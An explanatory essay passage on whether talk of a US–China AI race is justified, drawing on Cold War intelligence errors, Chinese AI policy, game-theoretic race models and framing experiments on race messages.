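*The Growing Missile Gap* repeats the newspaper columnist Joseph Alsop's prediction that the Soviet Union would have 1,000 ICBMs in 1961 and the United States 70, figures he said came from intelligence estimates. Day puts the true Soviet number at four in *Of myths and missiles*. The United States never had fewer deployed ICBMs than the Soviet Union during these years, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*.

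Part of the error came from confusing what the Soviet Union could do with what it would probably do. The 1957 figure described a possible force. Thomas Gates, the defence secretary, told Congress in January 1960 that earlier figures had dealt with "theoretical Soviet capability" and that he was now forecasting what was likely. But a forecast of the probable force issued the next month was still at least 35 times too high. Analysts had seen successful tests and assumed that mass production would follow. They later concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of these cumbersome missiles and wait for a better model.

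In April 1960 a working group of analysts reported that the Soviet Union had only one operational ICBM site, the test range at Tyuratam, according to a history published by the Defense Department. Its chairman briefed the CIA director, Allen Dulles, but the official forecast for 1961 had changed little by the presidential election that November. The CIA explains that analysts did not treat a lack of evidence of missile sites as evidence that there were none. That was reasonable while they could observe only a small part of the Soviet Union.

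The American estimate of Soviet ICBM launchers fell in 1961 because the intelligence agencies could see more of the Soviet Union. By the summer, according to a paper published by the State Department, the agencies' estimates ranged from "a few" launchers to 125. In the September estimate, which appears in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, they judged that they had good coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be. They had definitely identified missile bases for the first time, and had found none in many of the places they had suspected. The same evidence confirmed their earlier estimate of 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them aimed at America's allies in Europe.

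The high estimates benefited more than one party. The Air Force, whose budget depended partly on the missile threat, usually gave the highest estimate. John F. Kennedy, then running for president, preferred its figures to those he heard from President Eisenhower's officials. In his Arms Control Association article, Greg Thielmann says it is hard to be certain of the Air Force's or Kennedy's motives. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, clearly meant to mislead. He boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and told his son that the number mattered less than whether Americans believed in Soviet power.

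In the 1960s, analysts underestimated Soviet ICBM deployments by about as many launchers as they had previously overestimated them, according to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72*. The later error was smaller as a share of the total only because the force had grown so large.

### The Soviet bomb of 1949

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Five days earlier, CIA analysts had circulated a report giving mid-1953 as the most likely date. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) shows that their forecasts had become less accurate over time. In 1946 they expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. In July 1948, the *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (Atomic Archive) gave mid-1950 as the earliest "remotely possible" date.

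Analysts argued mainly that a shortage of uranium would hold back the Soviet bomb programme. The United States and Britain controlled nearly all the known high-grade ore, which was at least half uranium, and had restricted exports of equipment for processing it. Soviet mines often produced ore with only 1 or 2 percent uranium. The analysts also based their timetable on the Manhattan Project, although Soviet scientists had help from spies and captured German specialists and already knew that a bomb would work.

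There was good evidence against the forecast. A chemical engineer in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that his plant was making 30 tons a month of very pure calcium, a metal useful for extracting uranium. The United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Shipping papers showed the calcium going to a Soviet uranium plant. That much calcium was enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month, far more than the estimated ore reserves could support. The analysts trusted their estimate of the reserves, which rested on pre-war geological surveys, and discounted the evidence about the calcium. The same office was right about Soviet intentions, however. It repeatedly advised that threatening Soviet moves were unlikely to lead to an attack on the West, and Steury writes that later research has supported this.

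Compton and the CIA both reasoned from the American programme when they predicted when a rival would have the bomb. Compton assumed that Germany would make the same choice as the United States, and predicted a German bomb too early. The CIA predicted a Soviet bomb too late, with its analysts assuming that the Soviet Union would need the same materials and at least as much time. Officials who rely on chip controls to hold China back could make a similar mistake if Chinese developers find ways to manage with fewer or weaker chips.

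### China's aims

In the argument about China, people often combine three claims: that Chinese developers can match American systems or soon will, that they or their government are trying to reach AGI first, and that getting there first would bring a lasting advantage. Evidence for any one claim does not establish the others.

The published plans suggest that Beijing mainly wants to use AI throughout the economy. Transformer compares AI+ with Internet+, a 2015 programme that spread online services through existing industries, and says the most urgent aims of AI+ are faster growth and help with the country's demographic problems. The 15th Five-Year Plan, which China released in March 2026, does promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but it doesn't commit the country to a method or a date. The Chinese term for AGI also translates as "general-purpose artificial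 intelligence", which sounds less like a single decisive invention.

A public plan is weak evidence about a secret programme. No one could have learned about the Soviet bomb from a published economic plan. Better evidence is that the Chinese government has made no concerted effort to centralise control of the country's computing power, which Transformer considers necessary for any serious state attempt to build AGI by the American method. Such an effort would be hard to hide completely because it would involve very large numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity.

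Neither the Chinese nor the American government has taken over its country's data centres. In the United States, companies are trying to build AGI, so the fair comparison is with Chinese companies. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said that they want to build it too, but their companies have much less money for it. Zhipu has raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock-market listing, while OpenAI received $13 billion from Microsoft alone. That comparison exaggerates the difference, because Zhipu is a young company and Alibaba can fund research from its other businesses. Still, the gap is hard to reconcile with Alexandr Wang's claim that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States, unless he was counting something quite different.

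Low spending can also mean that a country wants more than it can afford. Kwan Yee Ng, who works on international governance at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, told Transformer that betting everything on computing power would make little sense for Chinese laboratories, because they have fewer advanced chips and less capital. If she is right, supporters of chip controls can argue that the controls partly explain why China's programme is modest, and China might become more ambitious if it could buy more chips. A small programme can also grow, as the Soviet Union's did when it went from very few deployed missiles in 1961 to a great many later in the decade.

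### China's distance from the frontier

Evidence for a close contest comes mainly from the models themselves. DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI released o1, and in Abiri's figures the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell to two percent. Outsiders can test many Chinese models directly, whereas analysts during the missile gap had to infer the existence of Soviet missiles from limited intelligence.

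The gap between release dates can still be a poor measure of how far behind a laboratory is. OpenAI may have had o1 working for months before releasing it, in which case DeepSeek was more than four months behind. A laboratory that held back a strong model would also look weaker than it was.

Some of the closeness may also come from copying. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Arbel and Tokson, who report the accusation, add that DeepSeek's V3 model repeatedly identifies itself as ChatGPT. This is weaker evidence, since a model could pick up the habit from text on the web. Anthropic competes with these companies and supports tighter controls on China, so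 it gains if people believe the accusation. However, its figures are specific enough for investigators to check.

A company that learns by copying the leader can stay a few months behind for years without ever getting in front. Such a company is not much of a threat if only the first to reach AGI benefits, but it is a threat if simply having the technology is dangerous. The Soviet Union became this kind of threat when it built an atomic bomb with the help of stolen information. Arbel and Tokson also argue that o1 moved the competition from computing power towards algorithms, where Chinese laboratories could produce new ideas of their own rather than only copy.

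American and Chinese researchers may also mean different things by AGI. Most American developers expect to reach it by training language models with ever more computing power. Zhu Songchun and the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao believe that true AGI needs a body that can act in the physical world. A Chinese laboratory could therefore sincerely say it was pursuing AGI while working on robots that few people in Washington would count as part of the race. American analysts once assumed in a similar way that the Soviet Union faced a deadline. They thought mid-1961 would be its best chance to gain an advantage, because American missile bases would soon be better protected, but Soviet leaders had already decided to wait for a better missile.

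Ordinary Americans have judged the two countries' positions poorly. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes a survey in which 52 percent of those asked about China rated its AI research above average or best in the world, while 46 percent of those asked about the United States rated American research that highly. A 2018 study had put China's AI capability at about half of America's. The survey dates from the same period, long before R1, so it can't be used to judge the present gap, but it shows that people can believe a rival is level or ahead when the available estimates put it well behind.

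### Can race talk create the rival?

Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the story of a race to decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction" because people could make it true by believing it. Arbel and Tokson call such a belief a "hyperstition". For the story to come true this way, Chinese leaders would have to notice American race talk, take it seriously and speed up their own programme in response.

Governments' statements about their own strength have affected what other countries believed or spent. Khrushchev's boasts helped convince Americans that they were behind in missiles, and Japan's announcement of the Fifth Generation project helped DARPA get funding. In the German case, by contrast, both sides kept their atomic work secret, and Germany gave its project less priority just as the United States was speeding up.

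The Soviet missile build-up of the 1960s is the most suggestive precedent. According to the CIA, American analysts underestimated it because they did not realise how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed American deployments. If fear of a missile gap that did not exist had made the American force larger, it may have helped to cause the Soviet build-up. But Soviet leaders would have been responding to missiles rather than speeches, and they may have wanted a large force anyway. In September 1961, American analysts still believed that the Soviet Union was aiming for several hundred launchers, even though they had drastically cut their count of those it already had.

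If China began a crash programme, it would also be hard to tell why. Its leaders might be reacting to American speeches, or to the chip controls, the enormous American data centres or the commercial success of ChatGPT. Good evidence for the prophecy would be an internal record in which Chinese officials gave American talk of dominance as their reason for funding AGI or dropping a safety rule. A rise in Chinese spending after new American rhetoric, while export controls and American investment stayed the same, would also help. The remark Samm Sacks heard in Shanghai suggests that such talk makes life harder for Chinese advocates of safety, but it was one person's opinion and did not concern a change in policy.

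So far, China's published policy offers little evidence that talk of a race is a self-fulfilling prophecy. American politicians and executives have talked about a race since 2017, yet the stated reasons for China's main AI programme are still economic, and the programme does not mention AGI. The phrase about AGI in the 2026 Five-Year Plan could be an early sign of a change, or planners may have noticed that DeepSeek and other Chinese companies were already trying to build AGI.

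## Mathematical models of a race between AI developers

Several groups have built mathematical models of competition between AI developers since 2013. A researcher can change one belief or payoff in a model and calculate how much less careful the competitors become, whereas historians cannot rerun the Manhattan Project without the fear of a German bomb. Because the models generally assume that finishing first brings a prize and that precautions slow development, they cannot show that a real AI race exists, but they can show which conditions would make one dangerous. Race talk might change some of these conditions, such as how much each side dreads the other's success.

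### The Armstrong–Bostrom–Shulman model

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability c is random and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ. Each team then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

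A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI is safe, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity towards its rivals. A team with e = 0 does not care who builds the AI, while one with e = 1 thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster. The model leaves out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team can gain by changing only its own. In their simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. They thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be or which approach would work. Since all the teams are in the same position, they choose the same safety level s, and each of the n teams wins with probability 1/n.

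If one team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount ε, its score rises by ε, so it now beats its best rival in cases where it would have lost by less than ε. The chance that the team's capability is less than ε below the best rival's is ε/μ, whatever that rival's capability. Winning instead of losing is worth s − s(1 − e), or se. The team therefore gains ε × se/μ.

The team also loses something. With probability 1/n it would have won anyway, and its AI is now more likely by ε to cause a disaster, which costs it ε/n. In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so se/μ = 1/n, which gives

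s = μ/(ne).

Because s cannot exceed 1, the teams choose complete safety whenever μ is at least ne. This is the formula in the 2013 report.

With μ = 1, two teams at maximum enmity choose s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Five such teams choose 0.2, which raises the chance to 80 percent. But if two teams have an enmity of only 0.4, the formula gives 1.25, so both take every precaution. They are still competing, but neither dislikes losing enough to accept more risk.

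The two hostile teams would both do better if they could agree to be safe. At complete safety, each has an even chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team lowers its safety level to 0.82, it wins two-thirds of the time and its expected payoff rises to 0.54. Its rival's best reply is to drop to a safety level of 0.70, the best reply to that is 0.62, and so on down towards 0.5. When both teams reach that level, each still has an even chance of winning, but its expected payoff is only 0.25.

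These percentages depend on how much the precautions slow a team down, so they are not forecasts. When μ = 1, the least capable team possible can draw level with the most capable one by dropping every precaution while the other keeps them all. Few real technologies can depend so little on skill. When μ = 2, two teams with no information take every precaution even at maximum enmity.

### How information about rivals changes the risk

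In the second case, each team knows its own capability x but not its rivals'. More capable teams can afford more safety. If s′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability, setting the gain from a small cut equal to the loss gives se(n − 1) = x(1 − s′). A straight line through zero satisfies this equation:

s = x/(ne − e + 1), again with a maximum of 1.

With two teams at maximum enmity, a team with capability x chooses a safety level of x/2. A team with a capability of 0.2 chooses 0.1, because it will probably lose unless it takes a large risk. A stronger rival knows that weak teams will behave this way, so it cuts its own precautions too. If the maximum capability, μ, is 1, even the strongest possible team chooses only 0.5, the same level that every team would choose if none knew its own or its rival's capability.

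In the third case, every team knows every capability. Suppose the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ and has chosen a safety level s. To overtake it, the second team must choose a safety level below s − Δ. Winning that way would be worth just under s − Δ, while losing to the leader is worth (1 − e)s. These two values are equal at s = Δ/e, so the second team has no reason to overtake if the leader's safety level is at or below that. The leader can therefore choose Δ/e without being overtaken, or complete safety if Δ is larger than e.

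Two teams with capabilities of 0.8 and 0.7 show how this knowledge can be harmful. At maximum enmity, a leader who knows only its own capability chooses a safety level of 0.4. If both teams know how close they are, the leader has to go down to 0.1, and the chance of disaster rises from 60 to 90 percent. But if the second team's capability is 0.2, the leader can relax and choose 0.6, so the same knowledge lowers the risk to 40 percent. The average effect depends on how often races are close and how much the teams mind losing. The formulas give these chances of disaster:

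| Teams | Enmity | μ | No information | Own capability only | All capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0% | 52% | 35% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

When capability matters a great deal (high μ), teams that know only their own capability rarely cause disasters, because a reckless team is a weak one and wins only if all the others are weak too. When every team knows the capabilities of all the others, two strong teams can still push each other into taking risks if their capabilities are close.

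Adding teams can make the race safer. When enmity is 0.5, μ is 5 and each team knows only its own capability, the chance of disaster is 3.0 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five, because a weak team is less likely to beat four others than one. In the other two cases, adding teams never makes the race safer.

Armstrong and colleagues suggested that teams should share information when capability matters little and enmity is low, and keep it to themselves otherwise. They recognised that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust needed for an agreement. In practice, AI developers can test one another's released models but not the ones still in the laboratory, so they are somewhere between knowing only their own capability and knowing everyone's.

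### Where race talk could enter the model

The model does not include rhetoric, so a race frame could affect the result only by changing what the teams want or believe. The examples that follow are an interpretation of the model, since Armstrong and colleagues did not estimate enmity for any real laboratory or government.

Race framing most obviously bears on enmity, the extent to which a team regards a rival's victory as a disaster even if the rival's AI works safely. Leopold Aschenbrenner in effect asked readers to see a Chinese victory this way when he wrote that the survival of the free world was at stake. Donald Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Rendall and colleagues quote, implies that coming second is worth little. In the model, two teams with no information and μ = 1 still choose complete safety when enmity rises from 0.2 to 0.5. Raising it by the same amount again,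 to 0.8, creates a 37.5 percent chance of disaster. If real developers behaved like this, a study of one speech might find no effect, even though another like it would have a large one.

High enmity can be justified. If a government would use AI to conquer its neighbours, others have good reason to fear it winning, and someone who points this out may be correcting a mistake. The model gives the same results whether the fear is reasonable or exaggerated. People could also reduce enmity by changing the payoffs. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds an arrangement for sharing the prize to the 2013 model, so that losing is less bad.

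Talk could also change how many rivals a team thinks it has. Two teams with an enmity of 0.4 and no information are completely safe. If a false rumour convinces both that a third team has joined, each lowers its safety level to 0.83, which means a 17 percent chance of disaster. Sam Altman's reported warning about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" could have had this effect if the people who heard it had been running a laboratory.

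A rival can also seem stronger than it is. In the earlier example, a leader at 0.8 that mistakes a rival at 0.2 for one at 0.7 would lower its safety level from 0.6 to 0.1. The model does not allow mistakes when capabilities are public, so this treats a false belief as knowledge. Exaggeration has the largest effect when it makes the race look close. A leader that is told its rival is far behind can relax, and a team that thinks it has no chance may give up.

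### Han's race in many rounds

The 2013 model gives each team a single choice. In *To regulate or not* (2019), by The Anh Han and colleagues, teams choose again in every round until one of them completes a set number of development steps. A safe team pays for precautions and moves at normal speed, while an unsafe team skips them and moves faster. The model assumes that a setback from unsafe development hurts only the unsafe team, and this assumption largely determines when safe behaviour can survive. A follow-up, *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), states the rules more fully. Teams also earn market income in each round in proportion to their speed, and two safe teams finish together and split the prize.

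A simplified version, without the costs and the market income, shows how the teams' choices affect their points. Suppose the prize is 60 points and a safe team needs 30 rounds to win it. An unsafe team needs only 20 rounds but may lose everything in a setback. A safe team gets nothing if its rival is unsafe. The table gives a team's average points per round.

| Chance of a setback | Both teams safe | Both teams unsafe | Unsafe team against a safe one |
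|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 80% | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

At 20 percent, both teams are better off if both rush, and a regulator who made them slow down would cost them money without protecting anyone else. At 50 percent, both would prefer a safe race, but each is tempted to rush while the other is careful, so a rule that bound both would help them. At 80 percent, a team facing a safe rival has no reason to cut corners, so competition need not reduce safety. But two teams that are already rushing would continue, because a team that slowed down alone to be safe would get nothing.

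*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) adds teams that copy whatever their rival did in the previous round. When a reckless team's risk of a setback could reach 90 percent, the only equilibrium among the four strategies was to start safely and then copy. At maximum risks of 10 and 60 percent, the equilibrium strategies started unsafely. The paper also tested a version of the game on people.

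The assumption that a setback is private, harming only the developer responsible, is reasonable for a faulty product that ruins a company's reputation but not for an engineered virus or an AI that escapes human control. Legal liability could shift some of the shared harm to the developer by forcing it to pay for damage to others.

### When a team that is behind takes risks

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, models two states that can learn more about a technology before deploying it. Each state's knowledge has three levels and can rise by chance from one period to the next. In each period, a state can deploy a version of the technology or wait. A more powerful version gives the state a better chance of winning, but below the top level of knowledge it is also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. A state at the top level can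 deploy without risk. Both states would rather lose than have a disaster occur, as in the 2013 model when enmity is below 1.

Waiting makes the technology safer but also gives the other state time to win. If enmity is moderate, or if even a risky version would give the lagging state little chance of winning, that state does not deploy one unless it catches up. If enmity is high and the state is only somewhat behind, it deploys a risky version, and the leader may take more risks in response. The danger then falls if the lagging state catches up, because it has a fair chance of winning without taking as much risk. Stafford and colleagues compare this to a race in which a runner who is far behind gives up, one who is level runs honestly, and one who is a little behind may be tempted to take a short cut.

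In this model a public near-tie can be safer than a moderate gap, whereas in the 2013 model it is always the most dangerous situation. The difference matters for race talk because speakers often say that their own side is about to fall behind. If a government already dreads its rival, this model predicts that persuading it that it is slightly behind could lead it to gamble. Many Americans thought they were behind a dreaded rival during the missile gap.

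Safety research can also backfire in this model. In one numerical example with an enmity of 0.3, both states always deploy the most powerful version they can build if the risk of disaster at each attempt is below about 17 percent. Above about 20 percent, there is an equilibrium in which neither deploys anything while one of them is ahead. Reducing the risk per attempt from 21 to 16 percent could therefore make a disaster more likely overall, because both states would start deploying systems they had previously held back. Larger improvements do reduce the total risk and, according to the draft, do so sooner when enmity is high.

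### Races that depend on luck

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins. Real research depends partly on luck, and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added a number m, which they call decisiveness, to measure how reliably a lead turns into victory. If two states have scores k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

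exp(m·k₁) / (exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)).

A lead of 0.1 gives a state a 52 percent chance of winning when m = 1 and a 73 percent chance when m = 10. As m becomes very large, the leader is certain to win and the results match those of the 2013 model. As m approaches zero, each state's chance of winning approaches 50 percent, regardless of who leads. Both states then choose complete safety because cutting precautions would hardly improve their chances, and competition does no damage however much they hate each other.

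Decisiveness also determines whether openness is dangerous. Two states that can see each other's capabilities may take fewer risks if they find they are far apart, but more if they find they are close. In a calculation with an enmity of 0.9 and μ of 1.44, public information was riskier than private information when decisiveness (m) was above about 6, and safer below that. Armstrong and colleagues' warning about too much information therefore applies mainly to races where a small lead nearly guarantees victory.

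Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate decisiveness with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much extra effort would help. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and American spending rose sharply. The example fits the model's prediction about effort better than its prediction about safety. Their main example of a risk taken for speed is the 1945 Trinity test, which went ahead despite Edward Teller's fear that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, but the physicists had calculated that this was very unlikely.

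Their model suggests another way that race talk can do harm. They warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress can raise the risk, because people who think a small lead will decide everything have more reason to cut corners. Their example was the excitement over language models, which they contrasted with a survey that gave even odds of AI surpassing people at all job tasks by 2060. That example is less convincing now. Rendall and colleagues cite a larger survey from 2023 that put a similar milestone at 2047, and say that estimates have fallen quickly since. The warning still holds, because AGI could arrive soon without a lead of a few months being decisive.

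Beliefs about a rival's character also affect how much risk a state accepts. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that autocracies mind a disaster less than democracies do, mainly because democracies try harder to avoid casualties in war. In their model, a democracy chooses a lower safety level against an autocracy than against another democracy, because it expects the autocracy to take less care. An American official persuaded that China did not care about AI accidents might therefore accept more risk at home, whether or not the claim was true.

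These models also drop the assumption that only the winner's precautions matter. If both states run dangerous tests, each gets only part of the benefit of its own caution, so both choose to be less cautious. That seems closer to AI, where a company in third place can still release a harmful model.

### Competition between companies

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models AI companies that each divide a limited budget between speed and safety. In the model, spreading the same total budget over more companies increases the share spent on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. Polborn had circulated a more general paper on the competitive development of dangerous technologies in April 2025.

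When there are more than a critical number of firms, they all keep racing even though they expect AGI to make them worse off. Suppose a firm values winning safely at 50 and a catastrophe at −100, and the chance of catastrophe is 40 percent. Even if it were sure to win, its expected payoff would be −10, so it would prefer that nobody built AGI. But if four other firms will race anyway, the firm can expect −40 if it stays out and −34 if it joins as one of five equal competitors. Joining would still be slightly better for it even if its entry raised the chance of catastrophe to 45 percent. The founders who said that somebody would build AGI anyway reasoned in much the same way. In this example, they would be right that joining served their own interests, but their entry would make everyone less safe.

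More money always speeds up AGI. When the number of firms is below the critical number, it also makes a catastrophe less likely, because the firms spend enough of it on safety, but above that number it makes a catastrophe more likely. A limit on computing power could therefore do harm in a market with two or three developers and help in a market with ten. These market sizes are only illustrative, since the critical number depends on the prize and the danger.

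Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that if one firm credibly commits to moving slowly and spending more on safety, the others should slow down too, according to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. In this model, rivals have less to fear and can be more cautious, but only if they believe the commitment. The promise in OpenAI's 2018 Charter was probably too vague to have this effect. A cautious government project could also slow the others down, so an extra competitor can make the race safer. These results contradict the usual assumption in race framing that a rival will use any pause to get ahead.

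*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker result by assuming a much worse fate for the loser. It describes a "suicide region" in which competitors invest and deploy as fast as they can despite expecting a loss, because a slim chance of surviving as the leader is better than certain doom as the follower. This conclusion follows easily from the premise that the follower is doomed, which is the most extreme version of a race frame. The paper still argues that well-designed private liability could deter unsafe deployment. A court could not collect damages after human extinction, but the paper argues that smaller accidents would have the same technical cause as extinction, so a developer trying to avoid lawsuits would also reduce the risk of extinction.

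*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. The firms can race forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. Hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. This drawback of secrecy does not appear in the 2013 model, where teams choose once and never have to check whether a rival is keeping its word.

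In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that a first-mover advantage can lead companies to release AI too early, especially when their systems are similar. Competition can also delay deployment, because a company may wait for a rival to release first and learn from what goes wrong. Google, which announced Bard only after ChatGPT's release, could fit both patterns.

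## Experiments and polls on race messages and race conditions

In a mathematical model, every developer works out its best move and makes it. Real people may not, so researchers have run experiments to see how they respond. A framing experiment can test the effect of talking about a race. Researchers give randomly chosen groups different descriptions of the same issue and compare their answers. Other researchers study how people behave in a race by paying them to compete and recording their choices.

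### Three messages about an arms race

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, tested messages about an AI race on 2,000 American adults in June 2018. The test was part of the GovAI survey in which more people gave high ratings to China's AI research than to America's. The polling company YouGov interviewed 2,387 people and selected 2,000 to match the adult population by age, sex, race and education.

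All participants first read that leading analysts thought an "AI arms race" was beginning, with the United States and China spending billions of dollars on AI for surveillance, weapons, cyber operations, propaganda and military command. A control group of 510 people read nothing else.

Another 505 people also read a nationalist passage. It reported that military and industry leaders wanted the government to invest much more in AI to stay ahead of China, and quoted a leaked memo by a National Security Council official. The official compared China's programme to the Manhattan Project and thought China was on a path to "getting there first".

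A third group, of 493, instead read a warning that the two countries might rush to deploy military systems they did not understand or could not control, and that an accident could escalate automatically to nuclear weapons. It ended with Elon Musk's opinion that national competition for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war. The last 492 people read the same warning with an appeal to common humanity at the end in place of Musk's opinion. The appeal cited Stephen Hawking, who warned that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation but thought that researchers could also create it "for the good of the world".

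All four groups then rated their agreement with two statements on a scale from −2 ("strongly disagree") to +2 ("strongly agree"). The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this might make the arms race worse. The second was that it should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race, even if it had to give up some of its advantages. Zhang and Dafoe counted each "don't know" as the average answer of the whole sample, and the averages in the table follow the same rule.

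| Extra passage | Agree with investing more | Disagree with investing more | Average on investing | Agree with cooperating | Average on cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 14% | 0.61 | 49% | 0.55 |
| Stay ahead of China | 48% | 17% | 0.54 | 46% | 0.46 |
| Warning, ending with Musk | 46% | 20% | 0.45 | 50% | 0.61 |
| Warning, ending with Hawking | 50% | 13% | 0.60 | 51% | 0.60 |

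The nationalist passage had no clear effect on either answer. Its readers were slightly less supportive of military investment than the control group, the opposite of what the passage argued for, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

Zhang and Dafoe measured what a nationalist argument adds once people have already heard about a race. The control group had also read that an arms race was beginning, and both statements mentioned the race again. The result therefore does not show that race talk fails to persuade people. To measure the effect of the race frame itself, the experiment would have needed a group that read about AI without any mention of a rival.

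### What the 27 percent means

Zhang and Dafoe report that the warning with the Musk quotation lowered agreement with military investment by 27 percent. This figure is the relative difference between two group averages, not the share of people who changed their minds. The average was 0.61 in the control group and 0.45 in the warned group, which is 27 percent lower before rounding.

A percentage of this kind depends on the scale's zero point. If Zhang and Dafoe had numbered the same five answers from 1 to 5, the averages would have been 3.61 and 3.45, a fall of about 5 percent. The shares are easier to interpret. The share of people who agreed with more investment was three percentage points lower, and the share who disagreed was six points higher. Zhang and Dafoe call this a slight decrease in their summary.

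Even this small effect may be due to chance. Three passages and two statements make six comparisons with the control group. If no passage had any effect and the comparisons were independent, there would still be about a one-in-four chance that at least one would be significant at the usual 5 percent level. Another reason for doubt is that readers of the Hawking version, who read the same paragraph about runaway escalation, supported military investment as much as the control group did. If the effect is real, it must come from the quotation. This is possible, because Musk named competition between countries as the danger, while Hawking talked about AI in general.

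Respondents' support for more military AI was almost unrelated to their support for cooperation with China, with a correlation of −0.05. Zhang and Dafoe conclude that anyone warning about an arms race has to explain how one policy hinders the other. They suggest testing longer messages, such as opinion articles or videos.

The participants read one short passage and answered immediately. Americans have since heard politicians and companies repeat the nationalist argument for years, which may have made it more persuasive or made people tired of it. The statements were also about military spending and diplomacy, and no participant had to decide whether to skip a safety test.

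### A race for two pounds

Fernández Domingos and Han asked people to choose between speed and safety in an experiment based on Han's earlier models and published in July 2026. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and put them in pairs. Each player represented a company in a "technological race". The researchers never mentioned AI in the instructions, but they promised "technological supremacy" to whoever made the most progress.

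In every round, both players chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. They also earned a little money each round. If both chose Safe, they got 1 unit each, and if both chose Unsafe, they got 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds, and from then on it had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The player who had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

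The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance rose with how often the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum that Fernández Domingos and Han set at 10, 60 or 90 percent for different groups. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30 percent chance of a setback. A player who lost the race faced no such risk, and one player's setback did not reduce the other's earnings.

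The table shows what a player could expect to earn, on average, in a game that lasted nine rounds.

| What the players did | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe once, against a rival who was always Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always Unsafe, against a rival who was always Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Both always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

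Even at the highest risk, a single Unsafe choice against a careful rival earned a player a lot, because a lead of half a step was enough to win the whole prize. If the rival then chose Unsafe too and neither stopped, both could end up with 7 units instead of 59. The players could not talk or sign an agreement, so each had to guess what the other would do.

### What the players did

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people. Their main analysis covers the 2,888 choices that 338 of them made after the first round. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a comprehension test on the rules. The average age was 28, and 44 percent were from South Africa. Participants chose Unsafe about 58 percent of the time.

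Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered two predictions. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also expected a player's taste for gambling, measured by a choice among six bets, to predict how the player raced. Instead, players chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time at both levels of risk, and their choice of bet did not predict their behaviour.

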